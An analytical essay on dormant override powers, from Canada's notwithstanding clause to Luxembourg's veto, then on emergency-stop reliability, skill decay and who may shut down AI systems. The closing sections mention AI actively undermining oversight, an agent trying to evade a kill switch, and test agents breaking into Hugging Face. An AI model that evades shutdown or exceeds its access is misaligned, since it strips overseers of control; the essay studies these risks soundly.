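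Politicians never agreed on how often legislatures should use the notwithstanding clause. Pierre Trudeau's justice minister, Jean Chrétien, called it a "safety valve" that legislatures would probably never use on anything controversial. But Peter Lougheed of Alberta, one of the premiers who had insisted on the clause, told his legislature in 1983 that it was there for major questions of public policy on which elected members disagreed with judges. Under Jennings's test, a convention exists only if the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and some of the most important holders of this power never believed they were bound to use it rarely.

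Quebec, which had not signed the constitutional settlement, at first used the clause routinely, putting it into every law it passed from 1982 to 1985 in protest. The mood changed in December 1988, after the Supreme Court struck down Quebec's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French and the province used the clause to keep outdoor signs in French only. Ministers resigned, and fury in English-speaking Canada helped to defeat a package of constitutional reforms. When the declaration expired in 1993, Quebec replaced the ban with a milder rule that needed no override.

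Other governments seem to have learned the lesson. In 1998 Alberta's premier, Ralph Klein, proposed using the notwithstanding clause to limit compensation for people whom the province had sterilised, but a public outcry led him to drop the idea almost at once. Brosseau and Dodsworth count only three uses outside Quebec before 2018, none of which achieved much. Yukon never brought its law into force, Saskatchewan did not need the override because it won in the Supreme Court, and Alberta used it to defend a definition of marriage that only the federal Parliament could set. From 2002 to 2017, Canadian legislatures used the clause once.

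In 2008, Albert, in *Advisory Review*, called the clause "desuete and inoperable" and beyond revival. He argued that Quebec's early overuse had damaged its reputation, so politicians avoided it, which made every later use look more extraordinary. Meanwhile, courts decided rights cases every year, and people came to assume that the judges were right. Albert cited an earlier study by Sujit Choudhry and Claire Hunter that found no definitive evidence that the clause had lost its legitimacy, but he thought using it was already politically damaging enough to deter governments.

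Albert (2018) returned to the subject in *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause*, a chapter whose full title also refers to reviving the clause. A month before the chapter came out in October 2018, Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, introduced a bill that used the clause to reinstate cuts to Toronto's city council, but he dropped it when an appeal court suspended the ruling against the cuts. Saskatchewan passed a law that year using the clause to protect funding for non-Catholic pupils in Catholic schools, and it too won on appeal before it needed the override.

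Later uses did take effect. Quebec invoked the clause in 2019 for Bill 21, its ban on religious symbols for certain public employees, and in 2022 for a law on the French language. Ontario used it in 2021 to limit election advertising by outside groups. In 2023 Saskatchewan used it to require parents' consent before schools call a child under 16 by a new name or pronoun. In late 2025 Alberta used it to end a teachers' strike and to restrict medical treatment for transgender minors.

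According to the jury report in the Canadian Political Science Association's *2026 John McMenemy Prize* (2026), Sigalet and Snow's *Notwithstanding Centralism* (2025) attributes the clause's return to courts striking down more provincial laws and to conservative provinces' worsening conflict with a Liberal government in Ottawa. Both would raise H, the harm a holder suffers by letting a ruling stand. But c, the downside of using the power, probably fell as well, because each premier could see what had happened to the last one who used it. Ford, François Legault of Quebec and Scott Moe of Saskatchewan all won re-election after using the clause.

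Albert was therefore right that politicians were reluctant to use the clause, but wrong that their reluctance would reinforce itself indefinitely. The clause keeps its reputation for being unusable only while no government tries to use it. If a government uses the power and keeps its majority, other governments lower their estimate of c, and the process that kept the clause dormant can reverse.

Ontario's government did misjudge c once. In November 2022 it passed a law that imposed a contract on about 55,000 education workers, banned them from striking, and used the clause to keep them from challenging the ban under the Charter. The workers walked out anyway, facing fines of up to 4,000 Canadian dollars a day. Other unions, including some that had supported Ford, prepared to join them. Within four days of passing the law, Ford promised to repeal it, and the legislature then declared that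 it had never been in force. The government backed down because thousands of people refused to comply and it could not run schools without them, not because the clause lacked legal force.

The people affected by most of the other laws had much less leverage. A teacher who wears a headscarf can't close a school system by staying home, and a transgender teenager can't vote. But leverage doesn't explain everything, since Alberta's teachers obeyed when their government used the clause against them three years later.

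#### The Bill 21 judgment

Civil liberties groups and an English-language school board spent seven years challenging Bill 21. The Supreme Court of Canada heard the case over four days in March 2026, with a record 51 outside groups and governments taking part, according to CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026). On 27 November it upheld almost all of the law. The court's plain-language summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026) lists six of the seven judges as agreeing that Quebec had used the clause validly.

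Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that the merits of an override are for legislatures to judge. A legislature doesn't need a pressing objective, and it doesn't have to wait for a court to rule against it. The long-standing expectation that governments would use the notwithstanding clause only as a last resort therefore has no legal role. Decades of little use may have weakened the clause politically, but they did not narrow it in law.

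The limits that held were written into the Charter. All seven judges struck down a ban on face coverings for members of Quebec's legislature, because the clause cannot override democratic rights. In 2023 an Ontario court had struck down the 2021 advertising law on the same ground. Three of the seven judges would also have held that a separate guarantee of equality between men and women limits the clause. The majority read that guarantee as only a guide to interpreting other rights. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, thinks the three were right, because in 1981 women's groups had persuaded the drafters to delete words that would have let the clause override the guarantee.

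### A president who sends laws to the voters

Under Iceland's constitution of 1944, a law takes effect even if the president refuses to sign it, but it must then go to a referendum, and it lapses if voters reject it. No president refused for sixty years. In 1993, for example, petitioners asked Vigdís Finnbogadóttir to refuse the law that took Iceland into the European Economic Area, but she signed it. Some lawyers thought the power was a formality, because under another article the president exercises authority through ministers.

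On 2 June 2004 Ólafur Ragnar Grímsson refused to sign a law restricting who could own newspapers and broadcasters. Parliament had passed it narrowly, and more than 30,000 people had signed a petition against it. Grímsson said a gulf had opened between parliament and the nation. Prime Minister Davíð Oddsson's party disputed his right to refuse. Ministers argued over what turnout a referendum should require, then repealed the law in July before one was held.

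The repeal left the legal question unanswered, but it made the power far more usable, because a president had refused a law and the law had then been withdrawn. Grímsson won re-election that June, although about a fifth of voters left their ballots blank, which many people took as a protest.

The next two refusals concerned Icesave, an online bank whose collapse in 2008 left Iceland in dispute with Britain and the Netherlands over who should repay British and Dutch savers. In January 2010 Grímsson refused to sign a repayment deal after roughly a quarter of the electorate had petitioned against it. This time the government disliked his decision but organised the referendum, and more than 90 percent of voters rejected the deal. In February 2011 he refused to sign a much cheaper version that parliament had passed by a large majority, and nearly 60 percent of voters rejected that too.

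In 2013 Grímsson signed a cut in fishing fees despite another large petition against it, and his successor, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, refused no laws in his eight years in office. A citizens' council that drafted a new constitution in 2011 kept the president's right to refuse laws and proposed letting a tenth of voters demand a referendum, but parliament never adopted the draft.

### A minister who blocked a Scottish bill

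The Scotland Act 1998 created the Scottish Parliament. Section 35 of the Act lets the Secretary of State for Scotland, a British cabinet minister, stop a Scottish bill from going for royal assent even when its subject is within the Scottish Parliament's powers. The minister normally has four weeks to act and must give reasons. One ground is that the bill changes the law on a matter reserved to the UK Parliament in a way the minister reasonably believes would harm how that law works. The British government had described powers of this kind as a last resort, and for 24 years no minister used section 35.

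The UK government's law officers could also challenge Scottish bills by asking the UK Supreme Court whether the Scottish Parliament had the authority to pass them, and they did so in 2018 and 2021. But that procedure can't deal with a bill that is within the parliament's powers but disrupts British law, so using it never amounted to a contrary practice that replaced section 35.

In December 2022 the Scottish Parliament voted by 86 to 39 to let people change their legal sex without a medical diagnosis. On 17 January 2023 the Secretary of State, Alister Jack, blocked the bill, arguing that it would interfere with equality law across Britain. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, called this an attack on the Scottish Parliament. Her government challenged the order in court, arguing that Jack simply disagreed with the policy and had no adequate legal basis for blocking it.

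In December 2023 Lady Haldane, a judge of Scotland's Court of Session, ruled for Jack. She treated section 35 as part of the devolution settlement and asked only whether he had met its conditions and acted reasonably. The Scottish government decided not to appeal, and the bill never became law. Polls had suggested that the bill was unpopular with Scottish voters, which probably helped Jack. Blocking a popular bill might have done much more damage to the union between Scotland and England, even if the court had upheld the decision.

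### A Grand Duke who lost his veto

Luxembourg's constitution once required the Grand Duke both to approve a law and to promulgate it, meaning to publish it formally so that it took effect. In 1912 Grand Duchess Marie-Adélaïde resisted a law that reduced the clergy's role in schools, one of several interventions that made enemies for her in parliament. She abdicated in 1919, largely because of her relations with the German occupiers during the First World War. For almost ninety years afterwards, her successors automatically approved what parliament passed.

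In December 2008 Grand Duke Henri told the prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, that he could not in good conscience approve a law permitting euthanasia. Juncker opposed the law himself, and most of his party had voted against it. He nevertheless proposed to amend the constitution so that the Grand Duke would promulgate laws but no longer approve them. Henri accepted the change. Parliament first approved the amendment within days, with almost no opposition, and approved it again in March 2009. The euthanasia law took effect soon afterwards.

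Juncker's position is the best evidence of why the power disappeared. He and many of his colleagues shared the Grand Duke's opposition to euthanasia, but they removed the power because they would not accept a hereditary ruler deciding the matter. Henri suffered much less than Kerr did in Australia. He remained Grand Duke until he abdicated in favour of his son in 2025, and Luxembourgers could respect his objection because it no longer had any effect.

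### What separates revival from removal

| | Canada | Iceland | Scotland | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long unused | One use from 2002 to 2017 | 60 years | 24 years | Almost 90 years |
| What set off its use | Court rulings, or the prospect of them | A media law, then two bank deals | A bill on changing legal sex | A euthanasia law |
| Who objected | Minorities, unions, civil liberties groups | The government | The Scottish government | Parliament and the prime minister |
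| How the dispute ended | Courts upheld most uses; a strike defeated one | Repeal in 2004, then two referendums | A court upheld the order | Parliament amended the constitution |
| What became of the power | In frequent use | Still available, used sparingly | Available, with a court ruling behind it | Abolished |

The length of disuse does not predict these outcomes very well. The power that disappeared had gone unused the longest, which fits the idea that disuse weakens a power, but its holder was also the only one without any democratic mandate. Iceland's power had gone unused for more than twice as long as Scotland's but recovered at least as fully.

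A mandate clearly helps a power survive its use. Icelanders elected Grímsson, and Canadians elect the legislatures that use section 33. Jack's mandate was weaker, since his party held only six of Scotland's 59 seats in the House of Commons, but he answered to a parliament elected by all of Britain. A power can also survive use by someone without a mandate, as the dismissal power did after Kerr used it in 1975.

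How broadly a power is applied matters less than one might expect. Henri and Jack each objected to a single law, while Canadian legislatures have overridden the rights of whole sections of the population and kept the power.

Luxembourg had no one who could settle the dispute. Grímsson's refusal passed the decision to voters, and the law stayed in force until they voted. Jack had to satisfy a judge that he had met conditions Parliament had written down in advance. A losing government could accept either result without accepting that one man's opinion outranked its own. If Henri had refused and nobody had changed the constitution, the law would have failed, and no court or referendum could have saved it. His reason made this harder to accept, because other people could not examine his private conscience, whereas lawyers on both sides could argue over Jack's claim about equality law.

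A more practical explanation is that those subject to a power abolish it when they can. Luxembourg's parliament could amend the constitution by a two-thirds majority in two votes at least three months apart, and it had the votes. The Scottish Parliament cannot repeal section 35. Removing Canada's notwithstanding clause would require at least seven provinces to agree to give up their own power. Iceland's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment both before and after an election, so a government that wanted to stop the president from calling referendums would first have had to seek re-election. In Australia, where the dismissal power survived, amending the constitution requires a referendum.

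Four cases cannot show which explanation is right, because Luxembourg differs from the others in its holder's mandate, its lack of a referee and its ease of amendment. The cases are also famous because something dramatic happened in them. A holder who considered using a dormant power and quietly gave up, or who got a bill changed by hinting at a refusal, would leave little trace.

A fifth case suggests that even a hereditary ruler's refusal need not lead to the power's abolition. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium would not sign a law permitting abortion. With his agreement, the cabinet declared him unable to reign and signed the law in his place, and parliament restored him less than two days later. Belgium kept royal approval in its constitution, which can be amended only after an election and by a two-thirds majority. This supports the explanation based on ease of amendment, though the Belgian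 government may just have found a quicker solution. The power now exists only on paper, because ministers have shown they can get round a refusal and a future king would gain almost nothing by refusing.

For a holder deciding whether to revive an old power, the possibility of abolition belongs in c. The holder's successors would also bear that loss, and a holder who acts from conscience or is close to retirement may not count it in full.

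### When the exception becomes routine

Canada's experience suggests that a dormant power, once successfully revived, may become so easy to use that it no longer works as a reserve. Canadian legislatures invoked section 33, or introduced bills that would have done so, about 14 times in the 36 years to 2017 and 12 times in the following eight. Totals vary with the method of counting. Albert had already counted 17 by 2008, and Koshan (2026), in *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta*, counts four invocations in two Alberta statutes in a single month of 2025. But every method shows a sharp rise, and use has spread from Quebec to provinces that had rarely used section 33 before.

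Quebec has continued to use the clause since its first success. BCCLA, a civil liberties group in British Columbia, reports that Quebec used it in 2025 to extend the ban on religious symbols to more employees and to school volunteers. In spring 2026, Quebec used the clause again for a law that widened the ban further and restricted prayer in public.

A power can be used often without being abused. American presidents veto bills regularly, and few people think the veto has lost its purpose. Lougheed and Allan Blakeney, who was premier of Saskatchewan when the provinces negotiated the clause, both complained in later life that governments used it too little. Supporters argue that elected members should have the final say on hard questions about rights, and that voters can remove them if they choose badly.

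The stronger complaint is about timing. In 1988 Quebec overrode a judgment that the Supreme Court had already given, so voters knew which right the province was limiting and why the court had objected. Most governments since 2018 have put the clause into a bill before any court could rule on it. They are trying to keep a judge's opinion from affecting the law at all, rather than correcting a ruling they think is wrong. About half of the bills that have used the clause since 2018 also went through the legislature in under a month, and some in less than a week, so members had little time to supply the scrutiny that courts could not.

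A president of Iceland who refuses too many laws risks losing a referendum, and a British minister who uses section 35 has to defend the reasons in court. A Canadian government with a majority can invoke the notwithstanding clause with a few lines in a bill and, since the November judgment, does not have to justify doing so to the courts. Apart from the five-year limit on each declaration, almost all the restraints on the clause are now political.

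The court may have created one new restraint. Mach (2026), in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, reports that four of the seven judges thought a court could declare that a law breaches Charter rights even while the clause keeps it in force. Such a declaration would not help a teacher who had lost her job. But Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote that citizens could learn from it how their representatives had chosen to override rights, and might remember this at the next election. Shalini Konanur, who runs a legal clinic in Ontario that took part in the case, expects more groups to sue now that they could win a declaration.

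Declarations would restore part of what made 1988 so damaging for Quebec, a public ruling against the government before voters judge it. A Saskatchewan case gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. In September 2023, a judge temporarily blocked the province's pronoun policy because it might harm children. Premier Scott Moe recalled the legislature early, used the notwithstanding clause within weeks, and won another election the following year.

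It is also uncertain whether courts have this power. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, argues that only one of the four judges, Nicholas Kasirer, needed to decide the point, because the other three would have struck the law down on other grounds. One of those three, Sheilah Martin, has since left the court. Saskatchewan's appeal over the pronoun law is due before nine judges in March 2027. Three of them have said courts may issue declarations and three have said they may not, so the answer depends on the other three, who have not yet given a view.

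## How skills, equipment and alternatives decay

In November 2022, Ontario's government had a law that banned its education workers from striking, but it had nobody else who could run the schools. The equipment, skills and alternatives that an override depends on can deteriorate while the legal right stays the same, and the holder may not find out until an emergency.

### Hidden faults

A fault in a pump that runs every day soon becomes obvious, but a fault in an emergency valve can stay hidden for years, because a valve that is stuck open looks the same as a working valve that has not needed to close. Engineers therefore schedule trials, called proof tests, to find such faults before an emergency.

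IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, gives a method for estimating how often a rarely needed device will fail. The simplest case is a single device that people need no more than once a year. Let λ be the yearly rate of dangerous faults that only a test would reveal, and let T be the number of years between tests. Just after a test, the device works. The chance that it has failed t years later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The chance of failure therefore climbs in an almost straight line from zero to λT, then drops back to zero at the next test. Its average is half the peak:

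average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

Suppose an emergency stop develops 0.02 hidden faults a year, or one every fifty years on average. With yearly tests, its average probability of failing when someone needs it is about 0.01. With tests every ten years, that rises to about 0.1, which is too high for even the lowest of the standard's four safety levels. After thirty years without a test, the chance that it no longer works is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 percent.

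Most of the formula's assumptions make the device look more reliable than it is. The formula assumes that faults arrive at a constant rate, although old equipment usually fails more often. It also assumes that every test finds every fault, that engineers repair faults at once, and that testing does no damage. It treats emergencies as unrelated to the device's condition, which is wrong if, for example, a fire burns through the cable to the stop button.

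The assumption that tests find every fault matters most for override rights. Suppose yearly tests find only 90 percent of faults, because they check that an order reaches the control room but not that the valve closes. The remaining faults build up for as long as the device is in service. Over thirty years, the average probability of failure is about 0.04, four times what the simple formula gives, and most of it comes from faults the tests can't find.

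A backup helps less when the same fault can disable both stops. If two stops fail independently and either is enough, the average chance that both have failed is about 0.00013 with yearly tests. If one fault in ten disables both, perhaps because both need the same login, the chance rises to about 0.001.

In this formula, T runs from the last time anyone found out whether the device worked, so using it in a real emergency resets T just as a test does. Disuse therefore harms equipment only when nobody tests it. An emergency stop that nobody has needed for thirty years, but that engineers test properly every year, is about as reliable as one used every year.

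The formula covers accidental faults but not sabotage. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law provides for halting dangerous systems, recounts that they discovered the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Many plants are designed to shut down when they lose power or a signal. This turns some hidden faults into unwanted stops, which are expensive but visible.

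A stop can also become inadequate while still working perfectly, because whatever it must stop has changed. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A following train would set them off, and its driver would brake. The 1933 rule book kept the same distances. But faster trains need more room to stop, and guards eventually had to walk so far that the method became impractical, a problem that a proof test of the charges would not have revealed. Railways replaced the method with radio, telephones and electrical signalling.

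Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar problem with AI as a gap between what the systems can do and what people can do to control them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even if no safeguard has got worse. They concede that neither has an agreed measure, so the idea is useful for framing questions but can't yet be used to measure the gap.

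### Skills that fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument about how human skills decay in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may no longer be good at running the process. Operators are also most likely to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than everyday operation.

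The operator must also know what state the process is in. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. In an emergency there is no time for this. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Experiments had shown that even motivated people can't watch attentively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens.

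Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She also warned that the first generation of operators relies on skills learned before automation, which later operators will not have. An organisation may therefore find that its staff can take over well for the first ten years and wrongly conclude that they will always be able to.

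Her paper drew together earlier research and observations from industry. Later studies support its main claim but show that some skills last much better than others. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by an average of 1.4 standard deviations, a very large drop. People lost mental skills faster than physical ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found the same difference among 16 airline pilots tested in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation removed. The pilots could still fly by hand, even those who rarely did so, but they had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising failed instruments.

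If the same holds for other overrides, a holder who hasn't used one for years will still be able to operate it but will be worse at judging when to do so. A drill that rehearses only the act of stopping would then exercise the skill that needs the least practice.

Daily experience can damage judgement too. In 2014 a release of toxic gas killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Alarms had sounded in the control room, but the staff had dealt with such alarms so often that they wrongly put them down to a long-standing problem with liquid collecting in the pipes.

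Airline pilots face a similar problem when they approach a runway too fast or too high. Airlines require them to abandon the landing and try again, but they do so in only about 3 percent of cases, according to Flight Safety Foundation research that Perez cites. The rule may seem less necessary each time a bad approach ends in a safe landing, as most do. This explains the low rate better than a lack of training, because pilots practise the manoeuvre. A tolerated crossing here seems to weaken the holder's own belief that acting is worthwhile, whereas in the threat model it weakens the governed party's belief that the holder will act.

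#### Doctors who used AI

The most widely discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to point out possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

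Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

Other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. The study covered 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. When they used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is also below the earlier rate. In most randomised trials, such AI has raised detection, so this result suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed. It could also mean that the doctors had become less attentive in general. The study is good reason to worry about lost skill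 and to run a better experiment, but it can't show how much skill the doctors lost.

### A stop button that nobody pressed

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. About 12 people walked past in the roughly 18 minutes before someone called the emergency services, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

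The escalator had a marked emergency stop button that anyone was allowed to press. Stopping it would have caused almost no inconvenience, because people can walk down a stationary escalator. Indifference may explain some of what happened, but not why the two people who tried to free him by hand didn't press the button. They were willing to help and seem not to have thought of it.

This is only partly a case of decay, because most riders have probably never pressed such a button or seen anyone do it, so they had no habit to lose. But it shows that a holder can have the right, the equipment and a good reason to act, and still fail to act because the override doesn't come to mind. Washington's transit authority once made this more likely by avoiding publicising its escalator buttons, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider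 was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

After McCluskey's death, the Boston area's transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped another person, and somebody stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider just ahead pressed the button and that the injured person hurt a hand. The campaign may have helped, but so may the news coverage of the death. The rider who pressed the button was also on the escalator, while many of the people who passed McCluskey were on the stairs beside it. The City of Cambridge's fire safety page *Escalator Safety* (2026) sensibly advises riders to look for the buttons before stepping on, so that they already know where the buttons are in an emergency.

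Organisations can forget lessons, just as individuals can. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm but saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Investigators reported that fear had spread because nobody seemed to be reacting. Much the same thing happened in 2023 at Clapham Common, where around 100 passengers got out of a train by themselves. The alarm worked both times, but passengers had no way of knowing that anyone had received it. The investigators thought that a failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park might have contributed to the Clapham Common incident.

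### Losing the fallback

Hart's power plant could lawfully dismiss the manager of its coal mine but had nobody else to run it. Organisations can put themselves in that position gradually by moving work onto a system and letting go of the people who used to do it.

Suppose that a hospital must read 100 scans a day, and that each delayed scan counts as 1 unit of harm. Switching off the hospital's AI for a day causes 5 units of harm through disruption, plus 1 for each scan that nobody can read in time. Each scan that the AI misreads causes 5 units. Suppose also, for now, that human staff make no mistakes. The hospital should stop the AI only if H, the harm from letting it run, is greater than c, the harm from stopping it.

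| | Scans the AI reads | Scans staff could read | c | Misread scans a day that justify a stop | As a share of the AI's scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 20 | 100 | 5 | More than 1 | 5% |
| Heavy use, staff kept | 80 | 100 | 5 | More than 1 | 1.25% |
| Heavy use, staff cut | 80 | 40 | 65 | More than 13 | 16% |

Heavy use doesn't weaken the override by itself. If the hospital keeps its staff, it should become quicker to stop the AI, because a given error rate now harms four times as many patients. If it cuts the staff, it should become slower to stop the AI and tolerate 13 misread scans a day, even though its legal right to switch the system off hasn't changed since the trial.

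Loss of skill makes the problem worse. With fewer staff, the remaining doctors must read 20 extra scans at each stop. If they are out of practice and misread two of them, c rises to 75 and the hospital should tolerate up to 15 misread scans. The hospital may not know this, since a staffing plan records how many doctors it employs, not how well they read scans without help. Staff cuts made in months would also take years to reverse, because new radiologists have to be trained.

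Holders may not know everything that depends on the system they are stopping. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters reasonably followed railway instructions and shut it down, but nobody made sure that the hand brakes could hold the train on their own. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

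#### Arguments about dependence on AI

Several recent works argue that people could lose control of AI in this way while keeping every formal right to stop it. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay prompted by a discussion at Britain's Foreign Office, observes that as other valuable things come to depend on a useful system, removing it does more damage, and those who would be harmed have a reason to resist. The essay predicted that this would be the first serious obstacle to shutting AI down, and that emotional attachment might matter as much as economic need. Users have since protested when companies withdrew models they liked. The essay relies on analogies and offers no measurements.

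The usual term for this is passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, as opposed to active loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine that oversight. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, take the distinction from the International AI Safety Report and apply a method from safety engineering. They treat an organisation and its AI as a control loop and look for ways each part could fail, such as the sensors or the controller's understanding of what is happening. They argue that small degradations in these parts can add up to a loss of control. Their framework gives safety teams a useful checklist, but it is not evidence that organisations are losing control now.

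Sienicki and Sienicki caution that delegating work does not prove that people have lost control, since they may still have effective decision rights, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Dependence becomes a permanent loss only if every realistic way to regain control disappears. This too is conceptual analysis, but it makes the claim easier to test, because an investigator could check whether a particular hospital or ministry still has a replacement.

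Perez offers data on whether people can stop AI systems. Two language models from different companies independently classified 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, of which 1,213 remained after screening. In about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In 632 incidents a stop would have been possible but was missing, and Perez examined whether the missing element was mainly legal or technical. For physical harms, it was mainly technical in 51 cases and mainly legal in 13. For agentic systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision, it was mainly technical in 30 cases and mainly legal in 5.

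These figures suggest that practical capacity is often the weaker part where AI acts in the world. They don't show that it has decayed, because many of these systems may never have had an adequate stop. The database also contains only reported harms, so it probably misses many occasions when a stop worked in time. The coding is imperfect too, since Perez checked 24 incidents where both models agreed and changed the answer in five.

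The study of programmers supervising coding agents comes closer to showing how dependence weakens oversight, because it recorded how they had come to rely on an agent's plans and test results at work. But it covered only their current habits, so it can't show whether they were better at catching errors a year earlier. To measure decay, researchers would have to ask the same people to work without AI at regular intervals and compare them with similar people who had never adopted it.

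Few organisations have a legal duty to find out whether they could work without AI. American rules already require hospitals, banks and electricity companies to plan for emergencies and recover lost systems. But Perez found that none of the rules or AI laws surveyed requires them to be able to deliver their services without AI.

### Disuse and dependence

People can lose the practical ability to use an override because nobody uses it or because everybody depends on the system, and the two problems need different remedies. In the escalator case, the problem was almost entirely that people were unfamiliar with the override. Riders had a staircase next to them, so dependence on the escalator did not keep anyone from pressing the button, and reminding people about it may have been enough.

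In the Polish colonoscopy study, by contrast, doctors found fewer adenomas after the AI arrived even though they still regularly worked without it. The centres assigned examinations at random, by date, to go ahead with or without the AI, and doctors did 47 percent of them without it. If the AI caused the decline, this much practice was not enough to prevent it. The decline was also too fast to explain easily as ordinary forgetting. The doctors may instead have changed how they looked at the screen and carried that habit over to days when the AI was off.

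For the most part, reserve powers are exposed only to disuse. Parliamentary systems always have a replacement government ready, because the opposition has a leader, a team of would-be ministers and a strong incentive to prepare for office. By 1975 people knew the procedure less well because it had gone unused, but Kerr still had Fraser ready to take over.

AI systems can suffer from both problems, and dependence makes disuse worse. A realistic shutdown test interrupts the service, so it disrupts more work as people move more onto the system. Managers then have reason to test less often, or to test only the parts they can check without stopping the system. If they test every ten years instead of every year, the chance that the emergency stop in the earlier example fails rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent.

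A short test may also give false reassurance. Switching a hospital's AI off for one minute a month would show that the switch works, and would keep T small for the switch. But the scans could wait a minute, so the test would not show whether the staff could read them. To learn that, the hospital would have to leave the AI off long enough for the backlog to matter, and it is reluctant to stop the system because of that backlog.

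## Who may shut down or override an AI system

A hospital can stop using an AI that reads scans, and the company that built the model can stop supplying it. A regulator may be able to make the company withdraw it, and in a few countries an official can demand that it be switched off at once. These rights overlap, but they stop different things and depend on different evidence. Most are too new for disuse to have weakened them, so it matters more whether anyone is required to keep them usable.

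### Operators

The people using an AI system have the most direct right to stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and migration control. The supplier must build such a system so that its human overseers can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state. If a program has sent half of a batch of payments, stopping immediately might be worse than finishing.

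Article 26 also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls a deployer, to suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must also tell the supplier and the national regulator. Perez points out that the supplier writes those instructions and that deployers can't inspect the model, so a deployer has little independent evidence to act on. Suspending its own use also doesn't stop other customers' copies from running.

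Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's login credentials. MuleSoft says the halt stays in effect even if the agent tries to evade it.

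### Developers

A developer that runs its own model can stop it for everyone and needs no law to do so. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set a rule for using this ability after a test went wrong in July 2026 and its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Fortune (2026) instead describes an automatic pause when the time runs out. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

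With an ordinary override, the system keeps running if an engineer is unsure and does nothing. This rule instead requires an engineer who is still unsure after half an hour to stop the system. Engineers can't easily be blamed for doing so, which lowers c, the downside of acting. If alerts are common, the pauses will also give staff regular practice. But if too many are false alarms, responders could learn to dismiss them quickly, as the control room staff at DuPont's La Porte plant did.

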